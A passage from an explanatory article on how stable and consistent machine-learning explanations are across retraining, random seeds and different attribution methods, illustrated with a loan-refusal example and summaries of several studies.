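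This guarantee covers only the prediction, so the explanation may still change when the input does. Suppose that the bank refuses anyone whose risk is at least 0.9, and that hiding an indicator sets it to zero. The first applicant's explanation lists only debts, and the second's lists only missed payments. In each case, the listed indicator is enough for a refusal, and revealing the other one doesn't change the decision. Both explanations are fully stable in Xue and colleagues' sense, even though changing each indicator by 0.01 replaced the entire list of reasons.

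*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing condition with a rate, the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ randomly chosen features become visible. Smoothing improves the guaranteed rate. If the bound for the original model allows the prediction to change in 20% of cases, the bound after smoothing with $\lambda = 1/4$ allows 5%. A rate is easier to achieve than a certificate for every combination, but even with a 95% guarantee, one extra patch could still change the prediction from goldfish to axolotl.

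## Retrained and updated models

If the bank retrains its model before Alice reapplies, the new version may refuse her for different reasons, even if it is exactly as accurate as the old one.

### Why equally good models use different features

The statistician Leo Breiman brought the term "Rashomon effect" into machine learning in 2001. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose error is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's.

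Correlated features are a common reason that explanations change when a model is retrained. Suppose that high incomes and low debt ratios always go together in a bank's records, so that after rescaling, income $x_1$ and debt ratio $x_2$ are equal for everyone. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then make identical predictions, and no amount of such data could be used to determine which is right. For an applicant one unit above the background average on both features, SHAP gives contributions of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), each correct for its model. The difference matters to the applicant because raising her income without changing her debt ratio would affect the first model's output but not the second's.

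In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a general version and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. If one good model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, a ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied.

The proof doesn't show how common the problem is, but Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They ranked features by average importance over many inputs, so the figure doesn't directly apply to the explanation of a single refusal.

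The type of model also matters. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, the one that the first tree uses therefore absorbs most of the information they share. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis, the importances of two equally useful features with correlation $\rho$ differ by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or 2.8 when $\rho$ is 0.8, though the researchers had to add a correction to match real models. Random forests grow their trees independently, so the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees increases.

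### Measuring the effect of the seed

To measure retraining consistency, researchers fix the input and the explanation method, train many models that differ only in their random seeds, and keep those with similar accuracy. They then compare explanations only where the models make the same prediction, because different predictions, such as an approval and a refusal, should have different explanations. They must also keep the explanation method's own noise out of the comparison, so Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and explaining.

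A training seed controls several sources of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these separately in pools of 100 neural networks. One pool varied the initial weights, another varied the order of the training data, a third varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a fourth varied everything. They used three tabular and two image datasets, kept the models within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best accuracy, and measured how many of the top 5% to 25% of features each pair of models shared.

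On the tabular data, explanations generally differed most when the initial weights varied, and varying everything gave similar results. The differences between pools were smaller for images. The size of the Rashomon set predicted disagreement poorly. Varying the initial weights often left the fewest models within the tolerance, but their explanations were the least similar.

These results held for four attribution methods, but the data-order and dropout pools each used a single set of initial weights, and different weights might have given different overlaps. Apicella and colleagues also suggest that chance agreement may be more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. That seems mistaken, because two randomly chosen tenths share a tenth of their members on average, whether a tenth is 307 values or two.

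In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks for each tabular dataset and compared the five features that had the largest gradients. Their reference level was the similarity between explanations of different people under the same model, which is more informative than chance.

| Dataset | Same person, different models | Different people, same model |
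|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% shared | 20% shared |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% shared | 55% shared |
| Adult (incomes) | 83% shared | 46% shared |

On German Credit, two models' explanations of the same application were barely more alike than one model's explanations of two unrelated applications. Removing one training record, with the seed unchanged, reduced the overlap to 49%. The dataset was small (800 records in this experiment), and the comparison included applicants on whom the models disagreed, so some of the differences were probably justified.

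Black and colleagues also proved that two models can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They start with an arbitrary bounded function, then add a constant to make it positive wherever the label should be positive and subtract a constant to make it negative elsewhere. These shifts don't change the gradients. However, the theorem only covers models whose labels match. If their probabilities also matched everywhere, their gradients would be the same.

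### Language classifiers

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French language model, with different seeds to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate, and the best and worst of these did not differ significantly in accuracy. They then explained only texts that all 100 classified alike. This strict condition would exclude many of the harder cases on CIFAR-10, where Apicella and colleagues found at least one disagreement among the near-best models for up to about half of the images.

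Each explanation gives every word a relevance score. An earlier metric, the signal-to-noise ratio, divides the variance of the average scores across words by the average variance of each word's score across models. Bogaert and colleagues showed that this ratio can be the same whether models rank words in the same order or in opposite orders. Suppose two models give a pair of words the scores (0.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), so both rank the second word higher. If the scores were (0.0, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.2) instead, the models would disagree about which word mattered more. Both cases have the same averages and variances, so the ratio is 0.25 in each.

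Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation between each model's explanation and the average explanation, which is 1 for both models in the first case, but 1 and −1 in the second. They average the explanations from 90 models and compare the result with those from the other ten, so that no explanation is compared with an average that includes it. Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores a constant added to all of a model's scores. They also recommend plotting the scores for individual words.

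Explanations were much more stable when training changed only the final classification layer than when it changed the whole network. For one 51-word text, the seven-word explanations from the 100 models with only the final layer trained used ten different words in total, while those from the fully trained models used most of the text. Even the fully trained models started from the same pretrained network, so models pretrained separately might differ more. Seeds also affect explanations built from a network's internal parts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that in a small dictionary of features, 92% of learned features had a match under another seed, compared with 55% in a large dictionary.

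### Whether the models really differ

An obvious reply to these findings is that different models should have different explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested whether the differences in explanations match differences in behaviour. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers use it when nobody knows a program's correct output. They check whether the program's outputs for related inputs are related to each other as expected.

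Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They explained 50 predictions per dataset with SHAP and LIME. Three of their five tests examine one model at a time. In one of these, changing the top-ranked feature should move the prediction more than changing the lowest-ranked one. This test failed in 6% of cases for houses and 20% to 26% for wine.

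The other two tests compare models. If two models' explanations name the same leading feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction. This failed for only 1% to 2% of such pairs on the housing data and 14% on the wine data. If the explanations name different leading features, each model should respond more strongly to its own. This failed for 66% to 76% of pairs. Passing this test requires two comparisons to hold, and 75% of pairs would fail if each comparison were an independent coin flip, so the differences between explanations were almost no help in predicting differences in sensitivity.

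Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artifacts of the explanation method. This conclusion is a serious problem for the reply, but the test behind it isn't decisive. SHAP measures a feature's contribution relative to background data, while the test measures the response to a shift from the feature's current value. That response may be zero even for a feature that contributes a lot. Leading features also disagreed in only 10% to 12% of cases under SHAP, and many of these may have been near-ties, where the models' sensitivities would be hard to tell apart.

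LIME's leading features almost never differed between models. The models may have relied on the same features, or LIME's simple approximations may have hidden differences between them.

### Three chest X-ray networks

Developers often update a model by training it further instead of starting again. Elangovan and Ting tested how this affects heatmaps. They took DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, three networks pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained them to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They adjusted only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data and every layer for the next ten, and compared heatmaps from the eighth and nineteenth passes.

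After fine-tuning, each network had an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of the classes. Of the 3,354 test images, Elangovan and Ting used the 2,430 that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages, so the changes in the heatmaps couldn't be due to corrected mistakes.

The heatmaps came from two methods: LayerCAM, which weights each location in a network's internal maps by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which combines gradients into one weight per map. Stability was measured by the overlap (IoU) between the earlier and later heatmaps. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable at 0.777, ahead of DenseNet201 at 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scored higher than InceptionV3, at 0.690 to 0.643. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, at 0.519 with LayerCAM and 0.383 with Grad-CAM++.

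Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and method together, and that regulators should require makers of medical AI to specify the method. They also recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its score hardly changed between methods.

The reversal is less general than it first appears. The averages weight rare classes heavily, so tuberculosis, which makes up 4.2% of the test images, accounts for 53% of the score.

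| Class | Weight | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

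The winning model differs between the two methods only for pneumonia. Tuberculosis accounts for all of InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM, since the differences in the other four classes roughly cancel out. Without the weights, that lead shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting call negligible, while DenseNet201 leads by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++.

The IoU scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image the heatmaps marked. Two random masks that each cover seven-eighths of an image would have an IoU of about 0.78. This may be relevant to InceptionV3, which had the highest IoU under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation between pixel values.

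The experiment shows that a stability score from one heatmap method may not carry over to another, even a closely related one. One counterexample, such as InceptionV3's drop from 0.720 to 0.404 on COVID-19 images, is enough to show this, but recommending an architecture takes more evidence. Elangovan and Ting report one training run per network, so their significance tests show that these trained networks differ, but not that a retrained DenseNet201 would behave the same way. The networks also had different room to improve during fine-tuning. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's was already 0.935.

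Arun and colleagues (2021) trained two InceptionV3 networks from different random starting weights to detect pneumonia, then correlated their heatmaps. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that the results varied widely by heatmap method. Its own experiments, on glaucoma, compared networks trained on different portions of the data and found median correlations mostly between 0 and 0.25 for two of the four architectures. Elangovan and Ting add that XRAI, the most repeatable method on InceptionV3 in the 2021 study, performed differently on another architecture.

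### Ensembles and averaged explanations

Combining several models can reduce dependence on the seed. In Black and colleagues' selective ensembles, the models vote on each input, and the ensemble abstains unless the majority is statistically significant. At a 5% threshold, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25%. Ten models need at least nine matching votes, and 20 models need at least 15.

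Ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other in the experiments. They abstained on 29% of German Credit applicants and on 3% to 6% of inputs in the other datasets. With 20 models, abstentions fell to 17% on German Credit and to between 1% and 4% on the other datasets.

The vote concerns only the prediction, however. Ten models could all refuse Alice, five because of her savings and five because of her credit history, and the ensemble would not abstain. Averaging the explanations addresses this more directly. Black and colleagues found that ensembling about doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%. If the true gap between two features is $\Delta$ and the standard deviation of that gap across models is $\sigma$, they recommend

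$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. With normally distributed differences, this leaves about a 5% chance that the average puts the features in the wrong order. As with repeated runs, no number is enough for an exact tie, so they report such features as tied.

The reply that different models should have different explanations is strongest here. If one model refused Alice, an average of the explanations from 25 models describes a combined model that wasn't used to decide her application. But the bank could use the combined model to make the decision. Shapley values are linear in the model's output, so if the bank averages the models' outputs, the average of their SHAP values is exactly the explanation of the combined model. Alice would then get an explanation that is both more stable and faithful to the system that refused her.

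This doesn't work for the importances that Caraker and colleagues average, because those importances don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. If income adds 20 points to a score in one model and subtracts 20 in another, it has no effect in the combined model, but its average importance is 20.

Averages can also conceal disagreement. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that explanations may fall into clusters, in which case the average may not resemble any of them. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature reached the top $k$. Either measure would be especially useful to someone studying why borrowers default, since disagreement between equally good models shows that the data are not enough to answer the question.

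### Advice that fails after retraining

If a bank updates its model after giving an applicant a counterfactual explanation, the advice may no longer work by the time the applicant has acted on it. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated advice for neural networks on four tabular datasets, then tested it on 200 changed versions of each network. The eight kinds of change included new seeds, resampled training data, different architectures and small random changes to the weights.

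After retraining, advice from a standard method based on the work of Wachter and colleagues still worked in 52% to 68% of cases, depending on the dataset. Yet even resampling the training data changed only 4.9% of the networks' test predictions. The advice probably failed this often because the method looks for a small change, so its advice ends just past the decision boundary. If retraining shifts the boundary slightly in either direction, such advice will fail about half the time.

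Other methods build in a safety margin. RobX tests noisy copies of the proposed profile and moves it towards a typical approved applicant until the model's output is high and steady. BetaRCE trains 32 other models and looks for advice that would work for most of them. RNCE and APΔS provide guarantees against small changes to the network's weights. The table gives the share of changed models for which the advice still worked. It also gives the average size of the recommended change across features, relative to each feature's typical spread.

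| Method | Still works: breast cancer | Still works: home-equity credit | Size of change: home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Wachter) | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.37 |

The most durable advice requires applicants to change two to three times as much as the standard advice does. The strict version of RobX hardly improves on the balanced one and requires considerably more change. But APΔS gave recommendations that were both smaller and more durable than the standard method's on three of the four datasets.

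The exception was breast cancer, where the APΔS guarantee gave little protection outside its scope. Its advice survived 94% of small weight changes but only 11% of retrainings with a new seed. Small weight changes altered only 0.95% of predictions on average, the least of any kind of change tested. *ElliCE* (2026) is designed to give broader protection. It approximates the Rashomon set with an ellipsoid and searches for advice that works for every model inside it. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not include it, and its guarantee covers only the models inside the ellipsoid.

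The reply that the explanations describe different models doesn't help Alice much. Her old counterfactual may have described the old model accurately, but she needs advice that will work on the next one. Still, asking her to save twice as much in case the model changes makes her pay for the bank's update. The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

### Monitoring explanations over time

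A model in use for years produces a stream of explanations. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose a Temporal Consistency Index for such streams. For each batch of inputs, they reduce the explanations to one number $F_t$, such as the median attribution of savings. They predict this number from earlier batches with a moving average that also follows trends, and calculate

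$$\mathrm{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2+r_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \frac{F_t-\hat F_t}{s}.$$

Here $\hat F_t$ is the prediction, $s$ is the typical spread of the series, and $\tau$ sets the value of $r_t$ at which an error receives half the maximum penalty. The index is 1 if every prediction is correct, and the individual terms show when the explanations changed unexpectedly.

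Ostrowski and colleagues tested the index on simulated data that alternated between stable and unstable periods. It detected several of the batches in which the data changed, even though the models' AUC never fell below 0.93. But they trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show how the index would respond to a model that keeps learning.

The index measures predictability, which isn't quite what an applicant cares about. If the main reason for refusals shifted steadily from savings to credit history over two years, the moving average would follow the trend and the index could stay high. Dividing by $s$ removes the scale, so fluctuations of 0.001 and 0.1 with the same pattern get the same score. A median can also stay constant while many individual explanations change.

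When a bank replaces its model, it can compare the old and new versions more directly by running both on the same saved applications. Among applicants whom both versions reject, it can measure how often the main reason changes, then compare that rate with the rate for two versions that differ only in their random seeds. If the rates are similar, the new data probably didn't cause the changes.

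## Different methods explaining the same prediction

If the bank keeps its model but switches from Kernel SHAP to LIME or integrated gradients, the main reason it gives Alice may change again. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. They interviewed data scientists about it, compared six explanation methods on four datasets, and asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations.

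### Who the 84% are

The study's most quoted figure is that 84% of practitioners run into such disagreements. It comes from interviews with 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Later papers sometimes make the figure sound broader. Elangovan and Ting, for example, cite it as 84% of "users" in a "large practitioner study".

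The figure counts people who had noticed disagreement, so it doesn't show how many explanations conflict. The interviewees were also more likely than most people to notice it. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through their companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, and 22 of the 25 almost always used several methods on the same prediction. In a later survey, 14 of 19 practitioners (74%) said they saw disagreements in their daily work. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

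### How much six methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used enough samples that adding more would have made little difference, so run-to-run noise shouldn't explain much of what they found.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" used three measures besides sign agreement, Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. Rank agreement is very strict. Runs A and B from the earlier loan example have a feature agreement of 0.67 for the top three but a rank agreement of 0, because savings and credit history swapped places.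 With partial credit for near misses, rank agreement would be 0.44.

On COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, feature agreement for the top five of seven features was relatively high. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because two random sets of five features out of seven share 71% of their members on average, just below the 75% threshold under which Krishna and colleagues consider disagreement non-trivial. The rank correlations are more informative. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants.

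Disagreement was worse on news articles. Rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

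The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, perhaps because complex models are harder to approximate. But some pairs of methods disagreed consistently even on logistic regression. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well.

### How practitioners chose

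In the survey, 25 people, about half of them academics, each looked at five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. Twelve had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. It isn't clear how typical these pairs were. The paper's main text says Krishna and colleagues picked examples with high disagreement, but an appendix says they picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike.

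When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third were based on intuition, and 23% concerned how well LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Relying on intuition is particularly risky. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible might have missed a real problem.

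Krishna and colleagues also asked the 14 practitioners who saw disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method; five had no answer; and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's statement that 86% relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure therefore refers to 12 people.

### Why exact methods give different answers

More computing time would not have settled most of these disagreements. As earlier examples showed, changing the background data or baseline can change an attribution even without sampling error.

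Methods can also disagree because features interact. In the first Shapley example, low savings and a short credit history together raised the risk of default by 60 points. Counting only what each feature does alone gives 10 points to savings and 20 to credit history. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full application, gives 40 and 50. Shapley values give 25 and 35. All three calculations are exact, but the first leaves out the 30 points that appear only when both features are present, occlusion gives all 30 to each feature, and Shapley values split them equally.

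*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement both to interactions and to the rule for filling in absent features. That rule matters most when features are correlated.

### One feature recorded twice

The following example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Suppose a bank buys records of missed payments from two credit bureaus, and the records always match. The bank's model uses only the records from bureau 1, and it outputs 1 (refuse) for anyone with a missed payment and 0 for everyone else. Half of past applicants have missed a payment, so the average output is 0.5. For an applicant who has missed a payment, the output is 1, and the explanation has to account for the 0.5 difference from the average.

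A conditional rule fills in absent features using only past applicants who match the known features. If bureau 2 reports a missed payment, bureau 1 must report one too, so the expected output is 1. A marginal rule, also called interventional, fills in absent features using all past applicants, so the expected output stays at 0.5 even when bureau 2's record is known.

| | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
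|---|---|---|
| Output with neither record known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with bureau 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with bureau 2 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of bureau 1** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of bureau 2** | **0.25** | **0** |

Both columns contain exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this undercuts a common argument for the method. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy certain axioms, but only after someone has decided what the output should be when features are absent.

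Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal rule because it describes what happens when someone changes one input to the program and leaves the others alone. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, which Kernel SHAP approximates with the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues think that the marginal rule is the correct one and that approximating the conditional rule more accurately would make SHAP worse.

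Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, but the conditional rule credited all ten. When they applied the rule directly to the training records, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. After the noise was added, no two patients had exactly the same value for any feature, so whichever feature came first identified the patient and received all the credit.

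A redundant copy of a feature can even change which reason comes first. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives formulas for this case. In the example with savings, credit history leads by 35 points to 25 when it appears once. If it appears twice, the conditional rule gives 30 points to savings and 15 to each copy of credit history, so savings becomes the main reason. Even added together, the two copies get only 30 points, down from 35.

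But Kumar and colleagues call the choice of rule a catch-22, because the marginal rule also has a serious problem. It creates impossible records, such as an applicant with a missed payment at one bureau and none at the other. The training data contained no such records, yet the model's outputs for them affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but produces harmless outputs for the artificial records that Kernel SHAP creates.

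### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the real model $f$ near the input $x$. Each finds

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\ell(f, g, x, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the input and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after that change. The methods differ in which changes they consider and in what $g$ has to match.

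| Method | Change to the input | What $g$ matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small random amounts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Add larger random amounts | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Add larger random amounts | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Shrink all features together very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Shrink all features together, by any factor down to zero | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Outputs |
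| LIME | Set random groups to zero, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Set random groups to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

This explains the pairs that Krishna and colleagues found. Suppose a credit score gains 2 points for every 1,000 euros of income and 5 points for every year in the same job. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and has been in the job for four years, the three methods that add random amounts return the slopes, which are 2 for income and 5 for years in the job. The other five multiply each slope by the applicant's value and return 60 for income and 20 for years in the job. The first group therefore ranks years in the job highest, while the second ranks income highest, even though the model is linear and every method describes it perfectly.

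Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d$. This is because every linear model has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and one can draw the second neighbourhood around that input.

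So no method can be best everywhere unless the model is linear, in which case $d$ is zero. But the theorem still allows one method to be better than another for a particular purpose, since the second neighbourhood may contain only inputs that don't matter for that purpose.

Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method rated least important, so a smaller change in the prediction meant a better score. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best depended largely on how the features were altered, and this is one reason that evaluation metrics also disagree with each other.

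Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by whether their explanations of a linear model recover its weights. For continuous data, this test favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. It is reasonable for someone who wants slopes, but an applicant who wants to know what made up her score needs the contributions, 60 and 20. Slopes also depend on units. Measuring income in euros instead of thousands of euros would reduce the slope of 2 to 0.002. Their framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, so it can't explain why the stability ranking of the chest X-ray networks reversed between heatmap methods.

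### Averaging and voting

One response to disagreement is to combine the explanations. *MESD* (2026) rescales each one so that its absolute attributions add up to 1, then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_e w_e\,\phi^{(e)}(x).$$

*WISCA* (2025) criticizes voting for ignoring the size of the attributions, and instead combines values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Such rescaling can distort an explanation. For example, attributions of −0.4, 0 and 0.1 become 0, 0.8 and 1, so the feature with the largest effect gets the lowest score. Taking absolute values before rescaling prevents this.

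Averaging makes sense if the methods estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent. If three such methods each identify the main reason correctly 70% of the time, at least two of them will be right 78% of the time. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) relies on this argument to combine explanations written by language models. The gain disappears if the methods always make the same mistakes. Explanations that language models write from different starting templates may well share some mistakes.

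Attribution methods often fail both conditions. For the applicant with two bureau records, averaging the rescaled explanations with equal weights gives 0.75 to bureau 1 and 0.25 to bureau 2, which is wrong under both rules. In the linear example, a vote among the eight methods would put income first by five to three. Leaving out LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion would reverse the result, so the outcome depends on how many related methods the vote includes.

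*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Two top tens picked at random from the 17 features would share about six. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper argues that averaging such rankings produces "a third ranking that is not the consensus of anything". This is right when the methods measure different things, but it wouldn't apply to averaging repeated runs of one method.

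Agreement is weak evidence of correctness for a similar reason. C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same explanation for mathematical reasons, so they would agree just as closely even if that explanation were useless for the reader's purpose. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all compare the input with versions in which some features are zero, so all three can miss a feature's effect if it rises and then falls back between zero and the applicant's value. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks, but warns that methods in close agreement "can still be jointly wrong".

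### Training a model so that methods agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) train models so that different explanation methods agree more. They add a penalty for the difference between two methods' attributions to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. On three datasets, this increased agreement on new inputs, including between methods that the penalty didn't cover. The gains, which they describe as modest, involved a trade-off with accuracy.

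The result for other methods is encouraging because it suggests that training did more than fit the model to two particular formulas. If the model has become simpler around each applicant, the explanations may also have become more accurate. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations of single predictions reveal little about a model unless one can assume that it is simple or robust. Training for agreement might help justify that assumption, but researchers would have to check directly whether the model had become simpler.

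High agreement can't serve as that check because the model was trained to produce it. A model could also achieve high agreement by changing its outputs on artificial records while keeping its outputs for real applicants the same, much like the discriminatory model that Kumar and colleagues describe. And as with ensembles, the explanations describe the new model, not the one that refused Alice.

### Choosing the method by the question

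The remaining response is to accept that the methods measure different things and choose the one that answers the reader's question. The gradient is suitable if Alice wants to know how a small rise in income would affect her score. Marginal Shapley values are better if she wants to know which fields separated her from the average applicant, and a counterfactual is better if she wants to know what would have got her the loan. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly treats Shapley values and the smallest sets of features sufficient for a prediction as equally correct explanations.

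This is the most convincing response, but it could be used to excuse any disagreement. To prevent that, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checks that a researcher should make before reporting that two methods disagree. The researcher should check that both methods explain the same output using the same features, baseline and rule for absent features, and measure how far each method's result is from one computed with many more samples. Comparing a plain gradient with Kernel SHAP fails these checks, as do most of the comparisons in Krishna and colleagues' study. If two methods that should give the same answer still differ after these checks, at least one probably contains an error.

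Comparing methods that pass the checks helps catch programming mistakes and sampling noise, but their agreement can't show that their shared baseline was appropriate. Agreement between methods with different purposes is more surprising, and suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend much on which method the bank chose. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data where such methods agree, so a bank might find that the choice matters only for some groups of applicants.

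Disagreement between methods can be informative. Kumar and colleagues consider a sensitive feature with a harmless-looking duplicate. If a lending model uses only the duplicate, the marginal rule gives the sensitive feature no credit, while the conditional rule gives it a share. A lender could pass a fairness audit by reporting only the marginal result. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each conditional value into a part from the model and a part from correlations in the data. For the two credit bureaus, the 0.25 for bureau 1 comes entirely from the model, and the 0.25 for bureau 2 comes entirely from its correlation with bureau 1. If an auditor saw that postcode's value came from the model and ethnicity's came from its correlation with postcode, they would know to examine how the model uses postcodes.

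## Whether a stable explanation is true to the model

Suppose the bank replaces its explanation software with a program that gives every applicant the same attributions: savings 0.5, credit history 0.3, loan duration 0.2. This program has perfect run-to-run consistency, input stability and retraining consistency, but it never uses the model, so nobody could learn anything about the model from it.

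An explanation can be the same for every input and still be correct. In a linear credit-scoring model, the slopes are the same for every applicant, so a gradient method correctly reports the same slopes each time. If the bank changed the model's weights, the gradient would change too, whereas a program that ignores the model would still output the same explanation.

Some real methods come close to this program. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model. Some popular methods produced heatmaps that looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector has perfect retraining consistency, and its output often looks plausible because outlines tend to coincide with the object in the picture.

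### Faithful explanations that change abruptly

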